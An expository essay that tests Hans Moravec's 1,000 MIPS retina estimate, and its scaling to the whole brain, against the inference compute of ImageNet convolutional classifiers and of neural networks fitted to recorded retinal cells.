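# ImageNet classifiers and Moravec's retina-based estimate of the computing power of human vision

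## What is being compared, and in what units

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, worked for decades on how fast a computer must run to do what a human brain does. His best-known answer appears in *Power and Presence*, a chapter of his 1998 book on robots. He began with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs already did something close to its job. He estimated that this job takes about 1,000 million instructions per second, then multiplied by the ratio of the brain's size to the retina's, which put the whole brain at 100,000 times the retina figure. Researchers call this the functional method. It counts the operations of an artificial system that already does the work of one part of the brain, then scales up.

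Image classifiers, which are programs that name the thing in a photograph, make it possible to check Moravec's estimate. Programs did this badly in 1998, but in 2015 researchers reported classifiers that made fewer errors than a person on ImageNet, a large public test. Moravec calibrated his estimate on vision, so it should be most accurate there. A classifier does part of what vision does, and anyone can count its operations.

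Moravec rated a nervous system by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic its behaviour. A classifier's operation count is only an upper bound on the computation its task requires, because a more efficient program may exist. A program that did everything human vision does with a tenth of the computing power Moravec estimated would show that his estimate is too high, but one that needed ten times as much would not show that it is too low, since the program might be inefficient.

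Speed is also useless without a working program. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, made this point against an early version of the estimate in his 1976 *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"*, where he doubted that the ideas of the day would guarantee human-level vision even on computers a billion times more powerful. Moravec could not have replied by counting the operations of a capable program, because none existed at the time.

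### From the eye to the cortex

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, counts about 100 million neurons of five kinds in the retina. Light-sensitive cells pass their signals through layers of intermediate cells to the ganglion cells, whose roughly one million outgoing fibres form the optic nerve. Each fibre signals differences in brightness across space or over time, meaning edges or movement, in one patch of the image. The nerve runs to a relay in the middle of the brain, which sends signals on to the visual cortex at the back of the head. The first cortical cells to receive them respond to simple things such as an edge at a particular angle, and cells further along respond to more complicated shapes. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, had already described the cortex as a stack of layers that produce more and more abstract representations. His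 essay *Ripples and Puddles* gives the visual cortex ten billion neurons, a hundred times the retina's number. Naming a dog requires the cortex, so a program that names dogs does some of the cortex's work as well as the retina's.

### What a convolutional network computes

The classifiers here are convolutional neural networks, which take in a photograph as a grid of numbers. In a grey image, each number runs from 0 for black to 255 for white (Birchfield 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). A colour image has three such grids, for red, green and blue. A typical network of the 2010s took in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers, and produced 1,000 scores, one for each category.

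Most of the computation in between happens in convolutional layers. Each layer has a set of filters, which are small blocks of numbers called weights, perhaps three positions wide and three high. The program places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. It repeats this across the whole image. A large sum means that the patch resembles the filter's pattern. Birchfield's heading for this is "a projection, restricted and shared". It is restricted because each output depends on one small patch, and shared because every position uses the same weights. Each filter produces a grid of sums, and the next layer applies its own filters to the stack of grids. A simple step between layers, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, keeps the layers from being equivalent to a single linear layer.

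*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the ResNet family of networks, describes low-, mid- and high-level features that build up with depth. People understandably compare this to the visual cortex, though the parallel is loose.

Training finds the weights. The training program runs a labelled photograph through the network, compares the scores with the correct label, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error (backpropagation), and adjusts every weight slightly. He and colleagues took up to 600,000 such steps with 256 images in each, or about 154 million image presentations. This is about 120 times through their training set, and each presentation involves a backward pass as well as a forward one.

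Running the finished network takes far less computation than training it. The weights stay fixed and the image goes forward through the layers once. The number of operations in that pass is the network's inference compute, which *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2021) defines as the amount required to process one input item.

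Inference compute is the right figure to compare with Moravec's. He asked how big a computer must be to do the retina's job, and left out the computing needed to learn how to do it. He expected the learning to happen on separate machines, with large computers at the factory processing the training examples and each robot receiving a copy of the result. The human counterpart of training would be evolution plus the years in which a child learns to see, and the retina figure includes neither.

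### The ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, about 14 million of them by August 2014, filed under nouns from WordNet, a database of English words. From 2010 its makers ran a yearly contest on part of the collection. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) set out the rules in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. The contest used 1,000 categories, none of which contained another, and from 2012 they included 120 breeds of dog. For the contests of 2012 to 2014 the organisers supplied 1,281,167 training images with labels, 50,000 more for checking progress, and 100,000 test images whose labels they withheld.

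The photographs came from Flickr and search engines. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, then voted on whether each picture showed its category. When the organisers checked 1,500 of the test images by hand, they found five wrong labels.

Each image carried a single label, and this created a difficulty. A photograph labelled "strawberry" might also show an apple, and an entrant had no means of telling which of the two the organisers wanted. They therefore let each program return five labels and marked it correct if any one matched. Formally, an image scores 0 if the true label is among the five and 1 if it is not, and the top-5 error is the average of those scores over all the test images:

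error = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ d(cᵢⱼ, Cᵢ)

Here N is the number of images, Cᵢ is the true label of image i, cᵢⱼ is the program's j-th label for it, and d is 0 for a match and 1 otherwise. Five different labels picked at random would all be wrong 99.5% of the time. The stricter top-1 error counts only the program's most confident label. Russakovsky and colleagues tried top-5 and top-1 error, along with a measure that penalized confusing two dog breeds less than confusing a dog with a ship. All three ranked the entrants in the same order, so from 2012 Russakovsky and colleagues used only top-5 error, the simplest.

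Allowing five guesses makes the test easier in a way the strawberry example doesn't show. A program that can't tell one terrier from another may list five terriers and still be marked correct.

Until 2011 the winners fed hand-designed image descriptions into fairly simple statistical classifiers. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won with a large convolutional network, now known as AlexNet. A year later the great majority of entrants used convolutional networks.

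### Instructions, FLOPs and multiply-adds

Moravec measured the speed of computers in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, so 1,000 MIPS is 10⁹ instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step of a processor, such as adding two numbers, fetching a number from memory, or jumping to another part of the program.

MIPS has a poor reputation as a unit of computing speed. *MIPS, MOPS, and Other FLOPS*, a supplement to a textbook on computer design, describes how engineers in the 1980s rated machines against the VAX-11/780, a minicomputer generally assumed to run at 1 MIPS. After four years Joel Emer, who worked for the manufacturer, measured it under a realistic load and found that it ran at 0.5. Ratings based on a chip's theoretical peak were worse. Intel's i860 of 1989 had a peak rating more than five times that of a rival machine, but the rival was about 15% faster on a standard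 set of test programs.

Computation in neural networks is measured in a different unit, the FLOP, which is one floating-point operation: an addition or multiplication of numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and for very large or small values. Supercomputer makers adopted the unit because their customers cared about floating-point arithmetic, not instructions in general. FLOPs usually means an amount of work and FLOPS means a speed, so the two are easy to confuse. Writing the speed as FLOP/s avoids this.

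MIPS measures computation per second, whereas a network's inference compute is measured per image, so comparing them requires assuming a number of images per second. Moravec's figure for the retina was about ten. At that rate, a network that needs 2 billion FLOPs per image would need 20 billion FLOP/s.

The basic step of a convolution is the multiply-add, also called a multiply-accumulate or MAC: multiply an input number by a weight, then add the product to a running total. *Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives the count for one layer and one image as

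F × F × M × N × K × K

where F is the width of the output grid, M the number of grids coming in, N the number of filters and K the width of a filter. The first layer in the network of He and colleagues makes a good example. It has 64 filters, each 7 wide, which run over 3 colour grids and produce outputs 112 wide. The product is about 118 million multiply-adds, for one layer and one picture.

Each of those steps contains a multiplication and an addition, so the layer takes about 236 million FLOPs. Many papers would nevertheless report 118 million, because they count a multiply-add as one FLOP. *Efficient Deep Neural Networks* notes that a multiply-add is strictly two operations but then uses "FLOP" and "multiply-add" interchangeably. Kaiming He and colleagues credit their 34-layer network with "3.6 billion FLOPs (multiply-adds)", which is 7.2 billion FLOPs in the strict sense. *A Highly Effective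 Low-Rank Compression of Deep Neural Networks with Modified Beam-Search* (2021) reports "no clear consensus" and counts a multiply-add as one FLOP. *Accuracy is not the only Metric that matters* (2023) counts additions and multiplications separately and halves the total to get multiply-adds. Desislavov and colleagues count a multiply-add as two FLOPs. Papers still spell out their convention. *Adaptive Inverted-Index Routing for Granular Mixtures-of-Experts* (2026), for example, states that it counts every addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, square root or logarithm as one FLOP.

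A reader who compares two networks using figures from different papers can therefore be wrong by a factor of two without any sign of the error. This is harmless if the gap being measured is a hundredfold, but it can reverse the answer if the gap is less than twofold.

Converting instructions to FLOPs is even less exact. The simplest rule counts one instruction as one FLOP. This fits Moravec's own usage, since *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) expands MIPS as "million instructions (or calculations) per second". But a simple program needs about six instructions for each multiply-add, which is two FLOPs: fetch the input, fetch the weight, multiply, add, advance a counter and jump back to the start. On a recent processor, one instruction may carry out sixteen multiply-adds at once. The one-for-one rule is therefore only good for rough, order-of-magnitude estimates.

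### What the answer depends on

Three choices decide how the comparison comes out, and counting operations more carefully settles none of them.

It matters which estimate is being tested. The retina estimate covers only the detection of edges and movements. The visual-system budget, the operations per second an estimate assigns to all of human vision, also covers the cortex and is much larger. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that in the 1980s he scaled from retina to brain by the number of neurons and got 10 trillion operations per second, while for the 1998 book he scaled by volume and got 100 trillion. Both calculations started from one billion operations per second for the retina.

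The comparison also depends on which classifier is chosen and how it is run. AlexNet, ResNet and the VGG networks, which an Oxford group published in 2014, differ widely in how much they compute. A researcher can run a network once on a single cut-out of the photograph, or many times on several sizes and cut-outs and average the scores. Kaiming He and colleagues, who developed ResNet, used five sizes for their best results, and they entered the contest with an ensemble, several trained networks whose predictions they averaged. Each extra pass adds operations, so a low error rate and a low operation count may come from different set-ups.

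Finally, "human-level" can have three senses. In the narrowest, a program equals or beats the recorded human score on one test. A broader sense requires core object recognition, the ability to name the main object in a briefly glimpsed image, under all the conditions in which people manage it, including blur, odd angles and unfamiliar settings. The broadest sense includes everything people do with their eyes, from judging distances to following a ball in flight, and a computing budget for the visual system covers all of that work. The contest's classification task did not even require locating the object in the picture, which Russakovsky and colleagues ran as a separate competition with its own scores.

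## How the retina came to be valued at 1,000 MIPS

The retina estimate comes from one line of multiplication. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, a passage from the same book chapter, starts with the million fibres of the optic nerve, each reporting one edge or movement. Robot-vision programs take about 100 instructions to make one such detection in a comparable video image, so a single image costs 100 million instructions. The retina seems to process about ten images a second. That gives

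1,000,000 fibres × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS.

Moravec's estimate of a billion instructions per second (1,000 MIPS) for the retina hardly changed in twenty years, though his wording did. In a 2000 article for the magazine *Cerebrum*, he put one detection at "a few hundred" instructions and the whole retina at "over 1,000 MIPS". At ten million detections a second, a few hundred instructions each comes to a few thousand MIPS. A later passage, which the Foresight Institute's *Early retirement how soon* quotes, gives at least 100 instructions per detection and at least 1,000 MIPS for the retina. The well-known 1,000 MIPS is therefore the bottom of a range, and by his own account the true figure could be several times higher.

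The figure of a million fibres comes from anatomy, and the neuroscientists quoted below use it too. The rest of the calculation needs more justification.

### What the fibres report

The retina does detect edges. Many ganglion cells respond to light in the centre of their patch but fire less when light also falls on the surrounding ring, so they respond weakly to even illumination and strongly to a boundary. Others respond to movement.

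Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Coefficient Giving, a foundation then called Open Philanthropy, lists several retinal computations that Moravec left out. Some ganglion cells anticipate where a moving object is going, and some signal when a flash is missing from a regular series. The retina also adjusts to light levels that vary about a billionfold over a day, and it helps suppress vision while the eye jumps from one point to another.

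The neurobiologist Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology gives a longer list in *The Standard Model of the Retina* (2025). Certain cells, he writes, fire when an object moves against its background and stay silent when the eye's own movement shifts the whole scene. Others fire more strongly for a surface that approaches than for one that recedes. He counts about 40 types of ganglion cell. Other counts are lower. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (Virgili and Marre, 2025) cites at least 32 types in the mouse and 23 to 32 in the macaque. E.J. Chichilnisky, who is developing an artificial retina at Stanford, put the human number at about 20 in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor E.J. Chichilnisky* (2020).

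This variety doesn't raise Moravec's total by itself. The optic nerve has a million fibres however many types they belong to, so extra types change what signals the fibres carry but not how many. The total rises only if an unusual signal takes more computation to produce than an edge signal.

Meister gives some reason to expect that the costs are similar. In his standard model a single kind of circuit, with different settings, produces nearly all the known behaviour. The light pattern goes into many parallel channels, which stand for the retina's bipolar cells. Each channel applies a filter over a small patch of space and a short stretch of time, then a rectifier, which sets negative values to zero. A ganglion cell adds up the results, giving each channel its own weight. In a simplified notation,

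G = Σᵢ wᵢ N(Kᵢ ∗ S)

where S is the light pattern, Kᵢ the filter of channel i, ∗ the operation of sliding that filter over the pattern, N the rectifier, wᵢ the weight and G the ganglion cell's response. This is a small convolutional network with two layers.

The rectifier is important because it lets a ganglion cell fire whenever light is rearranged inside its patch, even if the total amount stays the same. Channels that brighten pass their signal on, while those that darken pass nothing to cancel it. Physiologists who found cells like this in the cat were puzzled by them until they had this explanation.

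Moravec's list of functions was too short, but the functions he missed need the same kind of arithmetic as the ones he included. The amount they need may differ from his estimate, because he budgeted for a single detection per output and each output now takes a set of filters.

### Ten images a second

Moravec chose ten updates a second because at about that rate people stop being able to tell successive images apart. Carlsmith recounts that Moravec acknowledged in his 1988 book that people can still see a light flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second. The brain couldn't perceive the flicker unless the optic nerve carried it, so a full substitute for the retina would need more than ten updates a second. Meister estimates in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister* (2019) that the timescale of the immediate visual response is about ten milliseconds, which would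 mean a hundred updates a second.

Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, estimated in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989) that the retina performs about 10¹⁰ "analog adds" a second. An analog add is an addition of signal strengths of the kind nerve cells perform. Merkle assumed that the output of each of a million ganglion cells takes about 100 of these adds and is updated about 100 times a second. His total is ten times Moravec's because Moravec assumed only 10 updates a second.

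The closeness of the two totals shouldn't count for much, because Merkle assumed his 100 additions rather than measuring them and referred readers to Moravec's book for a fuller treatment of the method. His article is better evidence about the rate. A program that only has to recognise what is in view might need only ten images a second, but one that had to replace the eye would need several times as many.

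### What a hundred instructions buy

Moravec based the figure of 100 instructions on his experience writing vision programs for robots, rather than deriving it. The computer scientist Barak Pearlmutter told Carlsmith that he expected Moravec's estimates of this kind to be accurate.

As a rough check, at six instructions per multiply-add, 100 instructions are enough for about 16 multiply-adds, or one application of a four-by-four filter. Such a filter can find an edge in a video image with one point for each fibre.

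The eye's image is finer than that. Stephen Baccus, a neurobiologist at Stanford, told Carlsmith that the human retina has about 5 million cones, which work in bright light, and 95 million rods, which work in dim light (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus*, 2020). Suppose that each of Chichilnisky's 20 types of ganglion cell covers the whole retina once, as Meister says they roughly do. Each cone then contributes to 20 outputs, which makes 100 million contributions, or 100 per fibre. At one multiply-add each, a detection takes about 600 instructions. This leaves out the surrounding ring and the filtering over time, which would raise the count, and the sharing of intermediate sums between neighbouring cells, which would lower it. The figure is still closer to the "few hundred" of 2000 than to the 100 of 1998.

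Moravec also called his programs "very efficient". Since his figure came from working code, it can only reflect the least computation that any existing program needed, not the least that any program could need. He acknowledged this in *ripples and puddles*. The estimate assumes that a program copies the brain at the scale of edge detectors, each of which does the job of a few hundred neurons. Copying every neuron separately would take more computing power, perhaps a lot more. A program that reproduced only the overall result of much larger pieces of the brain might take less, but it would be harder to find.

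The figure of 1,000 MIPS works out to about ten instructions per second for each of the retina's 100 million neurons. That is too few to simulate a neuron, so the figure must represent the computing power needed to do the neurons' combined job by other means.

The 1,000 MIPS figure is an upper bound on the minimum computing power needed for edge and motion detection. It is probably too low for all the retina's functions combined, because it omits some of them and uses a slow update rate.

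### Networks fitted to recorded cells

Since Moravec's time, neuroscientists have found another way to estimate the retina's computing power. They lay a piece of living retina on a grid of electrodes, project a film onto it and record the spikes, the electrical pulses that ganglion cells send down the optic nerve. Then they train a neural network to predict the spikes from the film. Counting the operations in the trained network gives the estimate.

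Baccus and his colleagues built such a network from recordings of salamander cells. Its input is a grey film clip 50 pixels wide, 50 high and 40 frames deep, with one frame for every 10 milliseconds. Baccus's group worked out the cost layer by layer, counting additions and multiplications separately:

- The first layer has 8 × 36 × 36 units. Each applies a filter 15 pixels wide, 15 high and 40 frames deep, which comes to 187 million FLOPs.
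- The next has 8 × 26 × 26 units with filters 11 pixels wide and 11 high across all 8 channels, for about 10.5 million.
- The output layer needs about 11,000 for each ganglion cell.

The total is 197 million FLOPs for each 10-millisecond step, or about 20 billion FLOP/s. Almost all of that is in the first layer, which every predicted cell shares, so predicting 2,500 cells takes only 22.4 billion FLOP/s, compared with about 20 billion for one cell.

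Carlsmith had to decide how many cells to divide the cost among, and said he had no clear grip on how to choose. He used 2,500, one for every input pixel, which gives about 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell and 10¹³ FLOP/s for a million cells. Using ten, a typical number for an experiment, would have given 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Sliding the same filters over an image of a million pixels, with one pixel for each fibre, avoids the choice. All three layers together then cost about 1.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, so his choice looks reasonable.

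Carlsmith also considered a recurrent network that Eleanor Batty and colleagues had trained in 2017 on primate cells. The network feeds its own previous state back in at each step, and it takes a step every 0.83 milliseconds. He estimated about 10⁵ FLOPs per step and, because he did not know how the network would scale, attributed all of them to one ganglion cell. That probably overstates the computation per cell, because many cells shared the network's first layers.

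| Estimate | Work per fibre at each update | Updates per second | Whole retina, per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 100 instructions | 10 | 10⁹ |
| Merkle | 100 analog additions | 100 | 10¹⁰ |
| Salamander network of Baccus | about 90,000 FLOPs | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Recurrent network of Batty and colleagues, as priced by Carlsmith | about 100,000 FLOPs | 1,200 | 10¹⁴ |

The update rate accounts for a factor of ten between Moravec's estimate and the salamander network. The remaining factor of about a thousand comes from extra computation per output.

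These networks predict retinal responses well. Retinal cells don't respond identically to the same film twice, which limits how accurate any prediction can be. In *Higher-Order Convolution Improves Neural Predictivity in the Retina*, Azeglio, Calbiague Garcia and colleagues (2025) estimated this limit at a correlation of 0.80 for 26 salamander cells, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The design from Baccus's laboratory reached 0.72, and Azeglio and colleagues raised that to 0.75 by letting the first layer multiply neighbouring pixels as well as add them.

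Experts disagree about how much this achieves. Meister writes of a "remarkable state of completion" in the study of the retina. In a review the same year, Virgili and Marre say they think we still have limited knowledge of how the retina handles natural scenes, and report that networks seem to need at least three layers to handle films of such scenes. In 2020 Chichilnisky thought the field was "not that close" to reproducing the retina's code, although his laboratory had recorded from about 500,000 ganglion cells. There are too many possible stimuli to test them all, and cells also fire in correlated patterns, which a model fitted to one cell at a time may miss. Baccus said that his laboratory had not yet checked those correlations and had not really tested dim light.

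### Why predicting spikes may cost more than doing the job

Filling these gaps might make the networks bigger, but adaptation to light should add little. Meister told Carlsmith that a model with three variables gets it about 80% right, and that the ordinary forward processing would take up most of the computation.

There are stronger reasons to think that the networks are larger than they need to be. Their builders wanted accurate predictions and had no incentive to save operations. In the first layer of the salamander network, for example, each filter has 15 × 15 × 40 = 9,000 weights. If a filter could be split into a spatial pattern and a separate time course, the program could apply the 225 spatial weights to each new frame, store the result and combine the last 40 results, using 265 multiply-adds instead of 9,000. The number of multiply-adds in the whole network would fall more than fivefold.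 Only an experiment could show whether its predictions would stay as good.

A mouse model is a similar case. *Task-specific regional circuit adaptations in distinct mouse retinal ganglion cells* (2025) describes a network whose first layer slides two filters, each 65 pixels wide, over an image 395 pixels wide. By the formula for convolutions, this takes about 104 million multiply-adds per frame, and the network has at most 361 outputs. The filters span so many pixels mainly because the pixels are small. Since the filters come from fits of smooth, bell-shaped curves, a programmer could first average the image in blocks of three by three pixels and then use filters about 22 pixels wide. This would cut the work roughly ninefold with little effect on the result.

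Other retina models of the time are tiny. *Nonlinear spatial integration allows the retina to detect the sign of defocus* (2025) uses a two-layer model, with only four filters in the first layer, to predict how cells respond to still photographs. The model needs no filtering over time, which accounts for most of the salamander network's computation. The size of a retina model depends heavily on what it is built to predict.

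A network can also use more computation than necessary because its components are poorly suited to the task. Chichilnisky compared this to approximating a cosine with a polynomial of very many terms instead of simply writing down the cosine. A stack of filters and rectifiers may need many steps to do what a retinal cell does in one. Baccus similarly expected that his networks could become simpler if they included some of the retina's own nonlinear mechanisms. The multiplying layer of Azeglio and colleagues also suggests this, since a variant of it needed only half the training data to match an older network. That result doesn't show that the layer takes less computation to run, however, because the number of pixel pairs to multiply grows with the square of the patch size.

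The biggest difference is that a network fitted to spikes has to match each cell's firing in every 10-millisecond step, whether or not the brain uses that detail, while Moravec's program only has to find the edges and movements. A network that predicts spikes well may still not be useful. Baccus pointed out that a model could miss a tiger in the bushes and its correlation score would barely drop.

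The biology suggests a figure between Moravec's and the salamander network's. Meister and Baccus both think a retina model needs at most about one simple unit per cell, and possibly fewer, with each unit summing its inputs and applying a threshold. Carlsmith cites the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar's count of about a billion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, in the retina, though Carlsmith couldn't tell where the count came from. One multiply-add per synapse, a hundred times a second, comes to 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, which is 200 times Moravec's figure and a fiftieth of the salamander network's.

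Nobody has yet had a pressing need for a retina program that uses as little computation as possible. Artificial retinas might have created one, since an implant can't carry hardware that uses a lot of power, but Meister said that the electrodes hold them back, not computing. The electrodes stimulate many fibres at once, and surgeons can't tell in advance which type of cell each one will reach.

Carlsmith scaled these figures up to the whole brain, using multipliers from a thousand to a million. Moravec's retina estimate gave 10¹² to 10¹⁵ operations per second, while the fitted networks gave 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith treated the higher range as weak evidence. He was surprised that, if Moravec was right about edges and motion, the functions Moravec left out could multiply the computation required by ten thousand or more. He also noticed that an image classifier processing 224 by 224 pixel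 colour images ten times a second used about half as much computation as the salamander network needed for its 50 by 50 grey patch.

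## From the retina to the whole visual system

A classifier does some of the cortex's work as well as the retina's, so it should be compared with the estimated computing power of the whole visual system. Moravec calculated this directly in 1976, but in 1988 and 1998 he gave totals for the retina and the brain, with no separate figure for vision.

### A cortex a thousand operations deep

In his 1976 essay Moravec assumed that the visual cortex computes as intensively as the retina. His unit was a simple operation on a whole picture, such as subtracting the local average from every point so that the edges stand out. He put the thickness of the visual cortex at a thousand times the depth of the neurons that carry out one such operation. At ten images a second, the visual system then performs

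1,000 operations × 10 images per second = 10,000 operations per second,

each on a picture of a million points, one for every fibre of the optic nerve.

Moravec compared this with the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories at the time. A tightly written program needed at least ten seconds to apply one simple operation to a picture of 256 by 256 points. A full picture of a million points is sixteen times as large, so it would take 160 seconds. Ten thousand operations a second would therefore require 1.6 million PDP-10s. He then reasoned that a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture, and cut the number to 100,000.

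Moravec estimated that a PDP-10 carried out one instruction per microsecond (1 MIPS), so the two figures are about 1.6 × 10¹² and 10¹¹ instructions per second. At that speed, the 160 seconds also work out to 160 instructions per point, close to the 100 he used for the retina in 1998. In effect, he treated the visual system in 1976 as a stack of a thousand retinas.

The factor of a thousand is the weakest number in the calculation. The cortex is two or three millimetres thick, and a thousandth of that is less than the width of a neuron's cell body. The factor could make sense if it was the combined depth of the many cortical areas a signal crosses in turn, but Moravec gave no measurement of that. His sixteenfold reduction was also a judgement.

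The number of machines also depends on how they are wired and programmed. Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, guessed that the components of far fewer PDP-10s, "perhaps only one", could do the job if rewired for it. Programs written in interpreted Lisp, the favourite language of AI researchers, would need 10 to 100 times as many machines as his hand-written code.

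The 1976 essay also estimates the brain's computing power without relying on vision. It treats each of 40 billion neurons as a switch that can flip once a millisecond, which gives the brain 4 × 10¹³ bits per second, against at most 10⁷ for a PDP-10. By this estimate, 100,000 PDP-10s equal a fortieth of the brain, and 1.6 million equal two-fifths. Moravec's early work therefore left vision's share of the brain very uncertain.

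### McCarthy's objection

John McCarthy commented on the essay within three weeks. He accepted that the shortest path to artificial intelligence might well include the millionfold increase in speed that Moravec wanted. But he thought that the field lacked ideas more than speed, and that existing computers might already be capable of human-level vision if programmed well enough. He called Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were known "simply false".

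He supported this with Moravec's arithmetic. A thousand operations at 160 seconds each take 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, for one picture. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time on his research. The KL-10, a newer model, would need only 32,000 seconds, or less than nine hours. So if anyone really knew a brute-force method for seeing, they could run it on a single photograph overnight on a KL-10.

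This is a good argument, because a researcher can show that a method works on one image even if it is too slow for a robot to drive with.

Moravec gave a partial answer in his 1978 essay, where he described how slow computing limited his own work. He was trying to make a vehicle steer around obstacles using a television camera, and his program took several minutes to process each frame. He often couldn't tell whether a change had helped until the program had processed tens of frames, which took hours. He didn't test ideas that would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100, because each test would have taken days or weeks. Some of these ideas needed very little new programming. For instance, the vehicle took a picture every two feet, and he was almost certain that more frequent pictures would improve the results. On this view, a researcher with a fast machine finds the missing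 ideas by trying things. Moravec compared this with early aviation, where builders refined their wings after they had engines strong enough to get a bad aeroplane off the ground.

Researchers did later run vision programs slowly, much as McCarthy had suggested. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, lists what such programs could do at each speed:

- 1 MIPS was enough to track a white line or spot.
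- 100 MIPS could follow a road.
- 1,000 MIPS would give a coarse sense of three-dimensional space.
- 10,000 MIPS would find three-dimensional objects in clutter.

The last entry came from programs that took about an hour at 10 MIPS to pick parts out of a bin. An overnight run could therefore succeed, but only at this task. Moravec had no data beyond that point because, he wrote, research careers were too short and computer memories too small.

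The list suggests that progress in vision followed computer speed. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), a set of responses published in the same journal, the economist Robin Hanson questioned how far that pattern extends. He pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech and chess because they expected computer speed to limit those fields, and had worked instead on problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew. This weakens Moravec's claim about AI in general, but the people he was arguing against agreed with him about vision.

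The later history of ImageNet partly supports each man's argument. McCarthy was right that a method was missing, since the filters in a modern classifier come from training on labelled photographs and nobody in 1976 could have written them down. But a PDP-10 could not have found them either. Kaiming He and colleagues trained their networks on about 154 million image presentations. A PDP-10 needed ten seconds to apply one simple operation to a picture roughly the size of theirs, so one operation per presentation would have taken it about 49 years, and a classifier needs a great many. McCarthy's overnight test would have failed because no suitable program existed, and slow computers were probably a large part of the reason.

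### Scaling by neurons, then by volume

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec dropped the thousand layers and instead multiplied his retina estimate by 10,000, which gave 10¹³ operations per second for the whole brain. His later essay *The Universal Robot* repeats that figure.

In 2004 Moravec recalled scaling by the number of neurons, but that doesn't quite produce his figure of 10¹³. With 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, the ratio is 1,000, which gives 10¹² for the brain. He didn't explain the difference. He could have reached 10¹³ by assuming a trillion neurons, which was within the range of estimates at the time. A year after the book, Merkle put the number between 10¹⁰ and 10¹². Or Moravec may have compromised, since a ratio of 10,000 lies halfway, in orders of magnitude, between the neuron ratio and the volume ratio he used ten years later.

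In 1998 Moravec scaled his retina estimate to the whole brain by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. He took the brain's volume to be 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times that of the retina, which gave 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. That is 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons.

The ratio of 100,000 is hard to reproduce. The same paper describes a retina less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A full square centimetre at that thickness has a volume of 0.05 cubic centimetres, and the brain is 30,000 times larger. The retina is also larger than a square centimetre. An eyeball is about 2.4 centimetres across, so a lining for its back half covers about nine square centimetres. At half a millimetre thick, the lining has a volume of 0.45 cubic centimetres, which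 lowers the ratio to about 3,300. Scaling by volume would then put the brain at roughly 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, less than the 1988 figure.

Synapse counts better support the factor of 100,000. Moravec gives the brain 100 trillion synapses and Sarpeshkar gives the retina a billion, a ratio of 100,000. If the computing that nerve tissue does depends more on its connections than on its bulk, the 1998 total holds, although it then relies on a retina count of uncertain origin.

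Moravec thought that chess also supported the total. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS would, a thirtieth of the estimate for a human brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov's brain worked at one-thirtieth efficiency when playing chess. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and the match was equally consistent with a brain ten times as powerful working at one three-hundredth efficiency.

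### Whether the cortex costs the same as the retina

All of these versions assume that a piece of brain does as much computing as a comparable piece of retina. Anders Sandberg, another of the 1998 respondents, doubted this. He described the retina as highly optimised and very regular in structure, and so a poor sample of the brain. It also has to be flat to work, which puts its cells further apart. The cortex looks more like a dense three-dimensional network, and he thought it could have significantly more computing power.

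He also objected to scaling by volume, since the two tissues have different structures, and preferred a neuron ratio of 1,000 to 10,000. From this he concluded that Moravec's total might be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but his ratio implies that it would be too large. Multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by 1,000 to 10,000 gives 10¹² to 10¹³ instructions per second, compared with Moravec's 10¹⁴.

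Sandberg's other estimate is that the cortex needs 10¹⁶ instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure for the whole brain. He divided the cortex into about 100 million columns of roughly 100 neurons each and supposed that each column connects to 1% of the others, which makes 10¹⁴ links. He then assumed 100 spikes a second on each link and one instruction per spike.

Moravec replied that counting switching events doesn't measure useful computing. A structure can need many signals to do a small amount of useful computing, and a program only has to match the useful part. He defended scaling by volume by arguing that one large neuron takes about as much of the body's resources as two neurons half its size, so evolution should maximise computing per unit of volume rather than per cell. He suggested that a single neuron with ten thousand synapses might match 50 neurons with 50 synapses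 each.

Moravec conceded that the retina was not typical and said he would have used another structure if he had known of one with a convincing computational counterpart. He could not tell whether this made his estimate for the brain too high or too low. The retina must be thin and transparent, and vision matters a great deal to survival, so evolution may have packed more computing into it than into average neural tissue. His estimate would then be too high. But the rest of the brain doesn't have to be transparent, which may have allowed better designs, and in that case his estimate would be too low.

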